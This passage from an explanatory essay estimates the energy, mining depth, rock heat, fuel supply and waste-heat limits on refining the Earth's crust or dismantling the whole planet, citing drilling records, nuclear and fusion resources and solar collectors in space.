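| Waste heat | About 3.2 × 10²⁶ J | About 3.4 × 10²⁷ J |
| Time at today's human energy use | 670,000 years | 6.7 million years |
| Time with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | About 75 years | About 750 years |

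These totals are 200 and 2,000 times the energy needed to lift the same rock to the surface, so an estimate based only on digging and hoisting will greatly understate the time needed to turn the rock into anything useful.

The metal stores chemical energy, which it releases as heat if it rusts or burns. With today's methods, about a fifth of the energy used would stay in the products in the lower-energy case, and about a sixth in the higher-energy case. The rest would become waste heat during the work, much of it near the ground.

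The table's energy figures come from current industry, but a project on this scale couldn't use the same chemistry. Ironmakers mostly use coal to remove the oxygen from iron ore. Doing that for all the iron in the top kilometre would take at least 2 × 10¹⁸ kg of carbon, a few hundred times as much as all the coal geologists think exists. The project would have to use electricity, or hydrogen made from water, and would release the oxygen as gas. Splitting the whole layer into its elements would free about 1.8 × 10²⁰ kg of oxygen, roughly 35 times the mass of the present atmosphere.

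### What better technology could reduce

Grinding has the most room for improvement, since its theoretical minimum is close to zero, but the savings identified so far are more modest. Bardi reports that mines could cut their energy use by 20 to 30 per cent with measures such as better motors and fewer compressed air leaks, and that some milling could use less than half the energy it does now. A plant could also use heat from cooling melt to warm the next batch of rock. New methods don't always save energy. Treating gold ore with cyanide lets miners use much poorer deposits, but it takes more energy per kilogram of metal recovered than most other extraction processes.

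The mineralogical barrier is also a matter of technique. The least energy needed to separate a rare ingredient from a mixture is roughly

energy per mole = RT ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant (8.31 joules per mole per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and x is the ingredient's share of the atoms. In average crust, about one atom in 120,000 is copper. Collecting a kilogram of it therefore takes about half a megajoule in principle, and removing the oxygen from copper oxide adds about 2 MJ. Skinner's method would use nearly 100,000 times as much as the two together. Nobody knows how to close most of that gap, but no law of physics forbids it.

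Better machinery cannot lower the minimum energy needed to separate metals from oxygen. Any process that turns aluminium oxide into aluminium metal and oxygen needs at least about 29 MJ of work per kilogram of aluminium. An industry could avoid some of this energy use by keeping most of the silicon in glass, ceramic or cut stone, which would leave intact the bonds that take the most energy to break.

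Refining rock faster also takes more energy per kilogram, unless the industry builds far more equipment. A process reaches its thermodynamic minimum energy only when it runs infinitely slowly. Electrolysis cells, for example, need a higher voltage to produce metal faster, and the extra energy becomes heat.

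## How deep digging can go in hot rock

The energy figures so far assume that miners can reach the rock. Nobody has dug an open pit much deeper than 1.2 km, worked an underground mine much deeper than 3.7 km or drilled more than about 12.3 km straight down. Even the deepest hole would reach little more than a third of the way through continental crust of average thickness.

### The deepest pit, mine and borehole

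The deepest open pit is the Bingham Canyon copper mine in Utah, which is 1.2 km deep and about 4 km across, according to Guinness World Records' *Deepest open pit mine*. It opened in 1906 and is still working. Rock at that depth is typically about 40 °C, so heat is not an obstacle. The cost of removing ever more waste rock limits the pit's depth.

The deepest working mine is Mponeng, a gold mine south-west of Johannesburg. Its owner, Harmony, lists a shaft depth of 3,891 m below a reference level on its web page *Mponeng*, and says that miners work the gold-bearing layer at 3,160 to 3,740 m below the surface. The rock there reaches 66 °C, and the mine pumps an ice slurry underground to keep the air bearable. *Sequenced approach to achieve renewed gold ounces* (Frost, 2026) reports that Harmony is deepening the mine to 4.22 km, which would extend its life from 7 years to 20. The ore holds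 about 8 grams of gold per tonne, which makes it valuable enough to cover the cost of cooling, unlike ordinary rock.

The deepest hole is the Kola Superdeep Borehole in north-west Russia, where Soviet drillers aiming for 15 km reached 12,262 m in 1989. EarthDate, a radio series about geology, says they had expected a temperature of 100 °C but found 180 °C, and that the rock was creeping into the hole. They kept trying until 1992, when the money ran out after the Soviet Union collapsed. *Kola Superdeep Borehole*, an archived encyclopaedia article, gives a projected temperature of 300 °C at 15 km, too hot for the drill bit to work. The hole is about 23 cm wide at the bottom, and drilling a hole of that width and depth removes only about 500 cubic metres of rock.

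### Deep drilling in 2025 and 2026

China has come closest to the Kola record. The oil company CNPC finished Shenditake-1, a vertical well in the Taklamakan desert, at 10,910 m in early 2025. The drilling took 580 days, and the last 910 m took about 300 of them, according to Xataka's *En su empeño por ser una potencia del petróleo*. A rival company, Sinopec, reached 11,200 m at its Xinke-1 well in August 2026. 央广网's *一口深井的科技“固事”* (2026), from China National Radio's website, calls this the deepest well in Asia and gives a temperature of 230 °C and a pressure of 157 megapascals (MPa), about 1,550 times atmospheric pressure, at the bottom. The article doesn't make clear whether 11,200 m is the vertical depth or the length of the hole.

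Wells 8 km deep are now almost routine. The Tarim oilfield, where Shenditake-1 lies, has more than 270 wells at least that deep, according to a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (操, 朱 and 梁, 2026, *地下8345米，自主研发12000米钻机再展身手*).

American geothermal companies drill where hot rock is close to the surface, because they want heat more than depth. Fervo Energy measured 291 °C at about 3.4 km, according to Drilling Contractor's *Fervo Energy drills hottest well to date at giga-scale geothermal site*. At Newberry Volcano in Oregon, Mazama Energy connected two wells through rock at 332 °C about 3 km down, OKDiario's *An Oregon volcano hides rock at over 600° just 9,800 feet down* reports. In 2026 the company drilled another well there to 3,155 m in 15 days, and it next aims to reach about 4.7 km, where it expects more than 399 °C, according to Kenh14's *Mũi khoan "chạm đến kỷ lục" chỉ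 trong vòng 15 ngày*.

Quaise Energy, another American company, is trying to drill with a beam of millimetre waves, which are similar to microwaves, instead of a drill bit. Szondy's (2026) *Google taps Quaise’s rock-vaporizing geothermal tech for data center power* reports that the company aims to reach 20 km. It drilled 118 m with the beam at a test site in Texas, according to New Atlas' *Masers are the future of clean energy*, and was later approaching 1 km there, according to a company announcement in Casey's *Quaise Energy raises US$134 million in first close of Series B*. Libertatea's *Inginerii primesc 280.000.000 de dolari ca să foreze 5 km* reports that the wells for the company's first power plant, also at Newberry, would be only 4.3 to 4.9 km deep.

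### Temperature

Temperature rises with depth at very different rates from place to place. The averages below allow for surface temperatures between 0 and 20 °C.

| Site | Depth | Rock temperature | Average rise per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mponeng, South Africa | 3.7 km | 66 °C | About 13 °C |
| Kola, Russia | 12.3 km | 180 °C | About 15 °C |
| Xinke-1, China | 11.2 km | 230 °C | About 20 °C |
| Fervo's well, United States | 3.4 km | 291 °C | About 80 °C |
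| Newberry, Oregon | 3.0 km | 332 °C | About 110 °C |

In the upper part of a continent, the temperature typically rises by 25 °C per kilometre of depth. That rate can't continue, because rock 60 km down would then be at about 1,500 °C and partly molten nearly everywhere, whereas earthquake waves show that it is mostly solid. The rate falls with depth, partly because much of the heat comes from radioactive elements in the upper crust. The base of the continental crust is usually at 400 to 700 °C. The temperature reaches about 1,300 °C at a depth of roughly 100 km, or deeper under old continents, and then rises by only about half a degree per kilometre through the upper mantle.

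Electronics, rubber seals and drilling fluids tend to fail between about 150 and 250 °C, and ordinary steel loses roughly half its strength by 600 °C. Cooling fluid can partly protect a drill, as the wells at Newberry show. Drillers in Iceland accidentally hit magma at 900 °C, as *Scientists in Iceland drilled straight into 900°C magma by accident* (Moran, 2026) recounts. Their well, IDDP-1, was only about 2.1 km deep. *The superhot topic* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the casing, the steel pipe that lines a well, corroded and collapsed in both IDDP-1 and its successor, IDDP-2. The Icelandic consortium is now ready to drill a third well. Engineers can evidently reach very hot rock, but they haven't yet learned to keep equipment working in it for long.

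### The strength of rock

A rock wall has to carry its own weight. If the wall is h metres high, each square metre of its base supports a weight of density × gravity × h, and the rock there crushes once this exceeds its strength. The greatest height is therefore

h = strength / (density × gravity)

A good laboratory sample of granite can withstand about 200 MPa. With a density of 2,700 kg per cubic metre and gravity of 9.8 metres per second squared, a column of this granite would reach that pressure at its base at a height of 7.6 km. Natural rock is much weaker because it contains cracks and faults. If it is a tenth as strong, the limit falls to about 760 m.

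Miners slope the walls of their pits to keep them from collapsing. Bingham Canyon's dimensions imply an average slope of about 30 degrees, but 65 to 70 million cubic metres still slid down one side in April 2013. A pit with the same proportions that reached the base of the continental crust would be over 110 km across, and digging it would take about 3,000 years at the world's current rate of material extraction. A pit to the core would be about 9,600 km across, three-quarters of the Earth's diameter, so digging it would mean removing much of the planet.

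Tunnels and shafts need less digging, but the rock around them carries more stress. The load that the removed rock used to bear shifts to the rock around the opening, so the stress at the wall of an empty round shaft is about twice the pressure in the surrounding rock. At 3.7 km the overlying rock exerts about 98 MPa, so the stress at the wall is near 200 MPa, about the strength of good granite. This helps explain why mines have stopped at around 4 km. Miners also have to leave some ore in place as pillars. Frost reports that Harmony has studied four such pillars at two old mines near Mponeng and has so far found only one that it could safely remove.

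Boreholes can go deeper because they are full of heavy fluid that pushes back on the walls. The pressure of 157 MPa in Xinke-1 is about what a column of drilling mud 1.4 times as dense as water would exert, and it balances roughly half the pressure of the overlying rock. People could hardly work in a mine full of mud, though machines might.

### Rock that flows

Cold rock breaks under stress, but hot rock under high pressure slowly flows. In quartz-rich rock such as granite, the change begins at about 300 °C, which is normally reached 12 to 15 km down. Rock in the Kola borehole began to creep at a lower temperature, perhaps because the stress around a deep hole is so high.

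By a rough calculation, an empty tunnel at the base of the crust would close within years or decades. The stresses that bend deep continental rock are on the order of 10 MPa, and the rock takes several million years to change shape noticeably. The weight of the rock above the tunnel would put about 900 MPa on its surroundings, roughly a hundred times as much. Hot rock flows at a rate that rises with approximately the cube of the stress, so the rock around the tunnel would flow about a million times faster.

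Quaise's beam could solve the problem of drill bits failing in hot rock, but the hole would still need support. The company's earlier method turned the rock to glass, but according to New Atlas, it now turns the rock to dust, so drillers can't count on a thick glass lining to hold the walls.

### Removing cover over a wide area

Stripping rock from an area several hundred kilometres wide would also make the ground below rise. The crust floats on denser mantle rock that flows very slowly, and removing a heavy load lets that rock flow in from the sides and lift the crust. Parts of Scandinavia are still rising by about a centimetre a year, around 10,000 years after their ice sheet melted.

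The floor of a very wide pit would eventually rise by the thickness of the rock removed, multiplied by that rock's density and divided by the mantle's. Removing 30 km of crust with a density of 2.8 grams per cubic centimetre, over mantle with a density of 3.3, would raise the floor by about 25 km and leave a pit less than 5 km deep. The rise would take thousands of years, so a fast-growing industry might finish digging first. If the industry stripped the whole planet evenly, the surface would rise only slightly, because there would be no heavier surroundings for the rock to flow in from.

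Removing overlying rock immediately lowers the pressure on the hot rock below, which can melt it without any extra heat. Mantle rock begins to melt at about 1,100 °C at the surface, and its melting point rises by about 130 °C for each gigapascal (1,000 MPa) of pressure, or between 3 and 4 °C per kilometre of overlying crust. Removing 30 km of crust lowers the pressure by 0.8 gigapascals and the melting point by a little over 100 °C. The rock also cools by about 10 °C as it expands, but this offsets only a small part of the drop in melting point. Where the mantle was already at its melting point, slightly under a tenth of it would melt.

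The mantle just below an ordinary continent is at 400 to 700 °C, hundreds of degrees too cold to melt, and this cool layer is more than 150 km thick under the oldest continents. Removing the top 30 km of rock would cause little melting in these places, but it could cause a great deal under volcanic regions and young mountain belts. Volcanologists think something similar happened in Iceland at the end of the last ice age, when the loss of one or two kilometres of ice was followed by a burst of eruptions.

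Deeper stripping would remove the cool layer as well. Mantle rock that is 1,300 °C at depth would be well above its melting point once it was near the surface. About a fifth of it would melt, leaving a mush of crystals and magma under the miners.

### The heat in each kilogram

Cooling a kilogram of solid mantle rock from 1,300 °C to room temperature releases about 1.5 MJ, and a fully molten kilogram releases another 0.4 MJ as it freezes. For partly molten rock, 2 MJ per kilogram is therefore slightly high but good enough for an estimate. That is about 3 per cent of the escape energy and six or seven times the energy mines use to dig and grind rock.

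A freshly exposed surface at 1,300 °C (1,573 K) would lose this heat extremely fast at first. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives

5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 1,573⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁵ watts per square metre

Each square metre of exposed hot rock would radiate over 250 times the power that direct sunlight delivers to the same area in space, and nearly four million times the average heat flow through the Earth's surface today. An exposed area the size of Spain would radiate about as much power as the whole Earth receives from the Sun. If the surface could stay that hot, radiation would cool about 5 m of rock a day, or a kilometre in roughly 200 days.

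It can't stay that hot, because the outermost rock freezes almost at once and rock conducts heat badly. All the heat from below must then pass through a solid skin, which slows the loss and continues to thicken. The time for cooling to spread through a layer is approximately

time ≈ thickness² / diffusivity

where diffusivity measures how quickly a change in temperature spreads through a material. For rock it is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second.

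| Thickness of skin | Time to form | Heat escaping through it, per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3 hours | About 17,000 watts |
| 1 m | 12 days | About 2,200 watts |
| 10 m | 3 years | About 250 watts |
| 100 m | 300 years | About 25 watts |
| 1 km | 32,000 years | About 2.5 watts |

Because the thickness is squared, a layer 100 times thicker takes 10,000 times longer to cool. The formula gives only a rough estimate. The Kīlauea Iki lava lake in Hawaii, more than 100 m deep when it filled in 1959, took about 35 years to solidify. The formula suggests about a century for a lake of that depth cooling from the top and bottom, but rainwater seeping into the cracks sped up the cooling. Some lava lakes also cool faster because pieces of the skin sink and expose fresh lava.

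### Ways around the barriers

Of these barriers, only the limit on wall height would affect mining the top kilometre of land, and a project that removed the whole layer would have few walls to hold up. An industry could reach greater depths the same way, by removing the planet layer by layer from the surface. There would be no deep shafts to collapse or flow shut, and the rock being removed would never be under much pressure.

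Heat would still be a problem if machines mined the Earth layer by layer. If they removed hot rock at a steady speed, the cool layer beneath them would settle at a thickness of about the rock's thermal diffusivity divided by that speed. At one metre a year, they would work on about 30 m of cool rock but take 2.9 million years to reach the core. At one kilometre a year, the cool layer would be 3 cm thick and they would reach the core in 2,900 years. To reach it in a century, they would have to remove 29 km a year, leaving a cool layer about a millimetre thick. This speed is about sixteen times faster than a bare surface at 1,300 °C could cool the rock by radiation. The machines would have to remove most of the rock while it was still hot, and they would still have to get rid of the heat stored in the whole planet.

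Breaking the rock up makes it cool much faster. A slab 10 cm thick cools in hours, while a kilometre of solid rock takes tens of thousands of years. Water would help to crack the rock and carry off the heat, but boiling a kilogram of cold water absorbs only about 2.6 MJ, slightly more than a kilogram of hot mantle rock gives off. Cooling a layer of mantle about 1 km thick around the globe would boil away all the oceans. Radiating the heat to space uses no water, but the fragments would have to be exposed to the sky, because they would insulate each other if piled up on the ground.

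For a fast disassembly, it may be easier to leave the rock hot and handle it as a liquid. A shaft full of magma wouldn't need separate walls, because the magma would push back on the surrounding rock with nearly the same pressure as the rock exerts. However, only about a fifth of the exposed mantle would melt without added heat. That part could drain out as something like basalt, leaving behind a mass of magnesium-rich crystals. Melting the rest would mean heating it to between 1,700 and 1,800 °C, which would take up to about 1 MJ per kilogram, a small amount compared with the escape energy.

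Iron melts at 1,538 °C, so steel pumps and pipes would need cooling or would have to be replaced by ceramics such as magnesia, which melts at about 2,800 °C. Furnace builders already use another method: they cool a metal wall from the outside until a layer of the melt freezes onto it and protects it. Magma conducts heat poorly, which makes it slow to cool but would help here. Nobody has tried any of this on anything close to a planetary scale, but no known law of physics rules it out.

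The core would suit this method better than the mantle because most of it is already liquid. Its outer part is at about 4,000 °C, but the iron would cool as it expanded. On a rough estimate, it would reach the surface at a little over 2,000 °C, hot enough to stay liquid but not to boil.

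## Where the power could come from

Refining the top kilometre of land would take between 4 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁷ joules, and taking the whole Earth apart would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules. An industry with enough power stations could burn fuel as fast as it wanted until the fixed stock ran out. Sunlight will last for billions of years, but it reaches the ground at a fixed rate, which would limit the speed of the work.

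### Fuels from mines and wells

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, add up the world's remaining resources of conventional fuels. Coal accounts for 5.8 × 10²³ joules, oil for 3.3 × 10²² and natural gas for 2.7 × 10²². The total of 6.4 × 10²³ joules would meet human energy demand at today's rate for about a thousand years. The same energy would lift only about a third of the top kilometre of land to the surface, or refine less than 0.2 per cent of that layer.

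Known uranium resources would yield even less energy in today's reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith list 10.7 million tonnes, worth 5.6 × 10²¹ joules in these reactors, which mostly split uranium-235, only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Breeder reactors convert the rest of the uranium, and also thorium, into atoms that split easily. Splitting every atom would release about 200 million electronvolts per atom, or 8 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram. That raises the energy in the known uranium about 150-fold, to 9 × 10²³ joules, slightly more than all the fossil fuel. Seawater contains another 4 or 5 billion tonnes of uranium at about 3 parts per billion, enough for nearly 4 × 10²⁶ joules.

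### Uranium and thorium in ordinary rock

Much larger amounts of uranium and thorium are spread thinly through common rock. *Geoneutrinos and geoscience* gives a middle estimate of 8.2 × 10¹⁶ kg of uranium and 3.1 × 10¹⁷ kg of thorium in the crust and mantle together. The core probably has very little of either, because both elements stayed in the rock when iron sank to form the core. Splitting all the uranium and thorium in the middle estimate would release about 3.2 × 10³¹ joules. The review's low and high models give 1.9 × 10³¹ and 5.3 × 10³¹ joules.

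Current Earth models differ by a factor of three in their uranium and thorium content, and geoneutrino data haven't yet shown which model is right. Bustamante (2026), in *Geoneutrinos (and reactor neutrinos) do not visibly decay*, combines data from four detectors and finds an excess of geoneutrinos at Borexino in Italy but a deficit at KamLAND in Japan.

On the middle estimate, the crust holds 38 per cent of the uranium and thorium in less than 1 per cent of the rock. Huang and colleagues estimate that continental crust averages 1.31 parts per million uranium and 5.61 parts per million thorium. Splitting every atom of both metals would in principle yield about 550 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of rock, nearly nine times the energy that kilogram needs to escape Earth's gravity.

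In practice, a plant would get much less energy than this. If it recovered a quarter of the metal, the share that Brown and Silver thought fairly easy to extract from granite, and turned 40 per cent of the heat into useful work, it would get about 55 MJ per kilogram of rock. That is slightly less than the escape energy of 63 MJ, but still plenty for refining the rock and leaving the products on the Earth.

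The mantle's uranium and thorium couldn't supply enough energy to launch the mantle into space, even in principle. They would yield only about 5 MJ per kilogram of rock, less than a tenth of the energy now needed for that rock to escape Earth's gravity. Skinner's estimate for extracting copper from common rock implies that just breaking down the mica takes about as much energy, 5.6 MJ per kilogram. So with known methods, mining the mantle for nuclear fuel might produce no net energy.

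### Deuterium and the heat of the interior

Deuterium is a form of hydrogen whose nucleus contains a neutron as well as a proton. Two deuterium nuclei can fuse to make either tritium (an even heavier form of hydrogen) or helium-3, and each of these can then fuse with more deuterium. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if all these reactions run to completion, six deuterium nuclei release 43.2 MeV. That is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram, four times the yield of fission.

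Fusing the 33 grams of deuterium in a cubic metre of seawater could yield as much energy as burning about 400 tonnes of coal. Nachtrieb and Smith put the total for the oceans at 1.58 × 10³¹ joules. However, they use a volume of 1.386 billion cubic kilometres, which is closer to the volume of all the water on Earth than to that of the oceans alone, so 1.5 × 10³¹ joules is a better figure for seawater. The yield would drop to about 1.05 × 10³¹ joules if reactors did not also burn the helium-3 that deuterium fusion produces.

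Nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station. The deuterium total is based on fusing deuterium with itself, which takes more extreme conditions than the deuterium-tritium fusion most projects plan to use. Those projects would have to make their tritium from lithium.

The Earth's interior also stores between 1 × 10³¹ and 2 × 10³¹ joules of heat. It leaks out at 47 terawatts, and at that rate it would take around 270,000 years to supply even the lower refining total for the top kilometre. Extracting the heat faster is difficult because rock conducts it slowly. Heat engines also can't turn all of it into work. Disassembly would expose the hot rock anyway, but its heat would cover only a small part of the escape energy.

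### What the fuels could and couldn't do

The table compares each stock with the higher refining total for the top kilometre of land and with the Earth's gravitational binding energy. The nuclear entries assume that reactors use every atom.

| Source | Energy | Compared with refining the top kilometre (4 × 10²⁷ J) | Compared with the binding energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil and gas | 6.4 × 10²³ J | 0.02% | 3 parts in a billion |
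| Known uranium resources | 9 × 10²³ J | 0.02% | 3 parts in a billion |
| Uranium in seawater | 4 × 10²⁶ J | 9% | 1.5 parts in a million |
| Uranium and thorium in the crust | 1.2 × 10³¹ J | 3,000 times | 5% |
| Uranium and thorium in the mantle | 2.0 × 10³¹ J | 5,000 times | 8% |
| Deuterium in seawater | 1.5 × 10³¹ J | 3,800 times | 6% |
| Heat of the interior | 1–2 × 10³¹ J | 2,500–5,000 times | 4–8% |

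The Earth's deuterium, uranium and thorium hold 4.7 × 10³¹ joules in total, and disassembly would take about five times that. Under the high model for uranium and thorium, it would take three to four times the energy available. Miners could reach the mantle's share only by taking much of the planet apart, and without that share the multiple rises to about nine.

The deuterium in the oceans and the uranium and thorium in the crust hold about fifteen times the energy needed to lift the entire crust out of Earth's gravity, so fuel would not limit crust-scale mining. These fuels could also supply more than 10,000 times the energy needed to evaporate the oceans, which is far more than enough to make the surface uninhabitable. However, an industry that relied on them would run out of fuel long before it had dismantled the Earth.

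### Ordinary hydrogen, lithium and antimatter

The oceans hold about 1.5 × 10²⁰ kg of ordinary hydrogen, far more than their deuterium. Fusing a kilogram of ordinary hydrogen into helium releases about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules, so fusing all of it would release nearly 10³⁵ joules, almost 400 times the Earth's gravitational binding energy.

The difficulty is the first step, in which two protons (ordinary hydrogen nuclei) fuse to form deuterium. One proton has to turn into a neutron during the brief collision, and only the weak nuclear force can cause this. *Electro-Weak Transitions in A=2,3 Nuclei in Pionless Effective Field Theory* (2022) describes this reaction as by far the slowest in the chain that powers the Sun, and the one that sets the Sun's lifetime.

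Physicists compare such reactions using the S-factor, which measures how readily two nuclei react with the effect of their electrical repulsion removed. *Solar fusion III* (2024), a review of the reactions inside stars, gives an S-factor of 4.09 × 10⁻²⁵ for two protons and 2.03 × 10⁻⁷ for a proton and a deuterium nucleus, in the same units. The second is about 5 × 10¹⁷ times larger. Proton–proton fusion is so rare that nobody has measured its rate in a laboratory at the energies found in the Sun, and *Bayesian analysis of proton-proton fusion in chiral effective field theory* (2026) still calculates it from theory.

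The Sun can rely on this reaction because it is so massive. Each kilogram of the Sun produces about 0.0002 watts on average, thousands of times less than a kilogram of the human body. A reactor with the same output per kilogram would need nearly 900 times the mass of the Earth to generate 10²⁴ watts.

Higher temperatures speed up fusion, but not nearly enough. Experimental reactors confine a very thin gas, with around 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. By a standard formula for the reaction rate, a proton in such a gas at a billion degrees would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ years on average to fuse with another. Even at the density of the Sun's core, it would take several hundred thousand years at the same temperature.

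In some stars, carbon and nitrogen act as catalysts for hydrogen fusion, bypassing the slow step. This cycle produces about 1 per cent of the Sun's energy, according to *Solar fusion III*, and dominates in heavier stars. But carbon and nitrogen nuclei repel protons strongly, and a reactor hot enough to overcome that repulsion would lose far more energy as X-rays than it produced.

Lithium is harder to reconcile with the claim that the Earth lacks enough fuel. A proton can fuse with lithium-7 without the weak force, releasing 17.3 MeV. The mantle contains about 1.6 parts per million of lithium, so the potential energy is roughly 1.4 × 10³³ joules, over five times the Earth's gravitational binding energy. But the reaction is so slow that X-ray losses would again exceed the power produced, which makes lithium a poor reactor fuel too. The shortfall in the table therefore applies to fuels that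 engineers have some prospect of using, and a radically better fusion reactor could remove it.

Antimatter would not add to the energy supply, because the Earth has no deposits of it to mine and making it takes at least as much energy as it later releases. Today's accelerators use roughly a billion times more. Antimatter could still store energy very compactly, since a kilogram releases 1.8 × 10¹⁷ joules when it meets a kilogram of ordinary matter. Storing the Earth's binding energy would take about 1.4 trillion tonnes of antimatter.

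### Sunlight on the ground

Air and clouds stop nearly half of incoming sunlight before it reaches the ground. Averaged over day and night, about 185 watts reach each square metre. Covering all dry land with solar panels that are 25 per cent efficient would generate about 7 × 10¹⁵ watts, more than 350 times present human energy use.

That would be enough to refine the top kilometre of land in 1,800 to 18,000 years. Dismantling the Earth at this power would take over a billion years. The panels would stand on the rock to be mined, so the industry would have to keep moving them or float them on the sea. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, point out that a civilisation could exceed the limit on solar power at a planet's surface only by redirecting extra sunlight towards the planet or putting collectors in space.

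### Collectors in space

Even a fast disassembly needs only a small fraction of the Sun's output. Nachtrieb and Smith describe a swarm of independent satellites that would collect sunlight and send the power on by laser or microwave beam. The idea of such a swarm goes back to the physicist Freeman Dyson. A solid shell around the Sun would be mechanically impossible.

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the area of collectors required is

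area = power / (1,361 watts per square metre × efficiency)

The masses below assume an efficiency of 30 per cent. One kilogram per square metre is somewhat lighter than most complete satellite arrays today. Ten grams per square metre is about the weight of a plastic film 0.007 millimetres thick.

| | 10²⁰ watts | 10²⁴ watts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Sun's output | 1 part in 4 million | 0.26% |
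| Area at perfect efficiency | 7.3 × 10¹⁶ m² | 7.3 × 10²⁰ m² |
| Area at 30% efficiency | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ m² | 2.4 × 10²¹ m² |
| Mass at 1 kg per square metre | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ kg | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg |
| Mass at 10 g per square metre | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ kg | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ kg |
| Time to supply the energy for removing the crust | 570 years | 3 weeks |
| Time to supply the energy for removing the whole Earth | 79,000 years | 8 years |

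The smaller swarm would have an area nearly 500 times that of the Earth's surface. At 1 kg per square metre, the larger one would have about 3 per cent of the Moon's mass, which is roughly the mass of the whole asteroid belt and six times that of the top kilometre of all land. If it were made of film at 10 grams per square metre, it would need only about 6 per cent of the rock in that layer. Moving the collectors closer to the Sun would reduce the area needed, since sunlight at Mercury's average distance is nearly seven times as strong as at the Earth.

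The energy needed to build the collectors is a minor obstacle. A square metre of collector with an efficiency of 30 per cent produces about 400 watts. If it weighed 1 kg, it would generate the energy needed for it to escape the Earth's gravity in about two days. If making it took as much energy as making a kilogram of aluminium does now, 211 MJ, it would generate that in another six. Launching the material from the Moon instead would take only 2.8 MJ per kilogram, which the collector would generate in two hours. Building enough factories, launchers and transmitters would be harder.

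Solar collectors in space are therefore the most plausible power source for disassembly, because they use energy the Sun already releases and need no new kind of reactor. Crust-scale mining doesn't need them, but they would make it much faster than solar power collected on the ground could.

### Which sources add heat to the Earth

Burning fossil fuel or splitting uranium releases energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Balbi and Lingam treat nearly all the energy people use from such sources as heat added to the planet, and the same applies to fusion. Geothermal plants also warm the surface, by bringing up heat that would have taken far longer to escape. Wind and hydroelectric power add almost no heat directly, because they draw on motion that sunlight has already caused and that friction would have turned into heat anyway.

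Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed in any case. They add heat only if they are darker than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam express this as

new heat = power collected × (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

where A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and Aₛ is the share the panels reflect. Perfectly black panels would add 30 watts of heat for every 100 watts of light they converted into power, while a nuclear plant would add at least 100 watts for the same power.

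The formula assumes that panels convert all the light they absorb. At an efficiency of 25 per cent, black panels must absorb 400 watts of sunlight to generate 100 watts of electricity, so they could add as much as 120 watts of new heat. The true figure is probably lower, because most of the Earth's reflection comes from clouds and air, which panels on the ground don't affect. A typical nuclear plant releases about 300 watts of heat in total for the same electricity.

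Sunlight collected in space would otherwise have missed the Earth, so sending it here and using it adds heat, except for the energy that leaves with launched material or stays in refined products. If the smaller swarm beamed its full 10²⁰ watts to the Earth, it would deliver an average of about 200,000 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, nearly 600 times the average sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. Machines that used the power in space could radiate their waste heat there, but the machinery that lifts rock off the ground has to start on the Earth.

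## How heat limits the speed of disassembly

The Sun emits energy equal to the Earth's binding energy in 7.5 days, and low estimates of the time needed to dismantle the planet usually start from a figure like that. *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, a blog post about very large engineering projects, cites a calculation of 22 days by Robert Bradbury, who worked on such schemes in the 1990s. That would be consistent with converting about a third of the Sun's output into the work of lifting material off the planet. According to the post, the heating of the planet would be "major", but the 22-day figure does not account for it.

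The machines that receive the power, dig the rock and launch it release their waste heat at the planet. That heat can leave only as radiation or in the departing material. The simplest estimate includes only radiation.

### The minimum time

Let f be the waste heat released at the planet, as a fraction of the work that goes into lifting. If U is the binding energy, the whole job releases fU joules of heat. A planet of radius R and surface temperature T can radiate 4πR²σT⁴ watts at most. Dividing the heat by the rate at which it can leave gives the minimum time:

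t = fU / (4πR²σT⁴)

An f of 0.1 means the machines lose 10 joules for every 100 joules of lifting, so they are about 91 per cent efficient overall. Machines that are 50 per cent efficient have an f of 1.

| Surface temperature | Heat the whole Earth can radiate | Time at f = 1 | Time at f = 0.1 | Time at f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ W | 34 million years | 3.4 million years | 340,000 years |
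| 600 K (327 °C) | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ W | 2.1 million years | 210,000 years | 21,000 years |
| 1,000 K (727 °C) | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ W | 270,000 years | 27,000 years | 2,700 years |
| 2,000 K (1,727 °C) | 4.6 × 10²⁰ W | 17,000 years | 1,700 years | 170 years |
| 3,000 K (2,727 °C) | 2.3 × 10²¹ W | 3,400 years | 340 years | 34 years |

An f of 0.1 is already optimistic. It allows an average of 4.2 megajoules (MJ) of heat per kilogram of rock, and a receiver that turned 90 per cent of a power beam into electricity would use up that allowance by itself. Extracting metal at 10 MJ per kilogram would release about twice the allowance, so nearly all refining would have to be done in space. At an f of 0.01, the allowance is 0.42 MJ, and digging and grinding rock as today's mines do would use three-quarters of it.

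### The temperature a fast schedule implies

The same formula gives the surface temperature for a chosen disassembly time. Taking the Earth apart in one year at an f of 0.1 would release 7.9 × 10²³ watts of heat, or 1.5 billion watts per square metre. To radiate that much, the surface would have to be about 12,900 K. Each square metre would radiate about 25 times as much power as a square metre of the Sun's surface, which is about 5,800 K. On Bradbury's 22-day schedule, the Earth's surface would be about 26,000 K.

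No material is solid or liquid at such temperatures under ordinary pressure. To finish in a year with the surface at 2,000 K, the machines could lose as heat no more than about 6 joules for every 100,000 joules of lifting.

### What machines can stand

Ordinary electronics and steel couldn't withstand 1,000 K, but engines designed for high temperatures might. Lerner, in *A High Pressure Mercury Turbine Cycle for Use in Spacecraft*, proposed a turbine that would take in heat at about 1,200 K and give it off at 600 K. But if the planet's radiating surface were at 600 K, disassembly at an f of 0.1 would take over 200,000 years.

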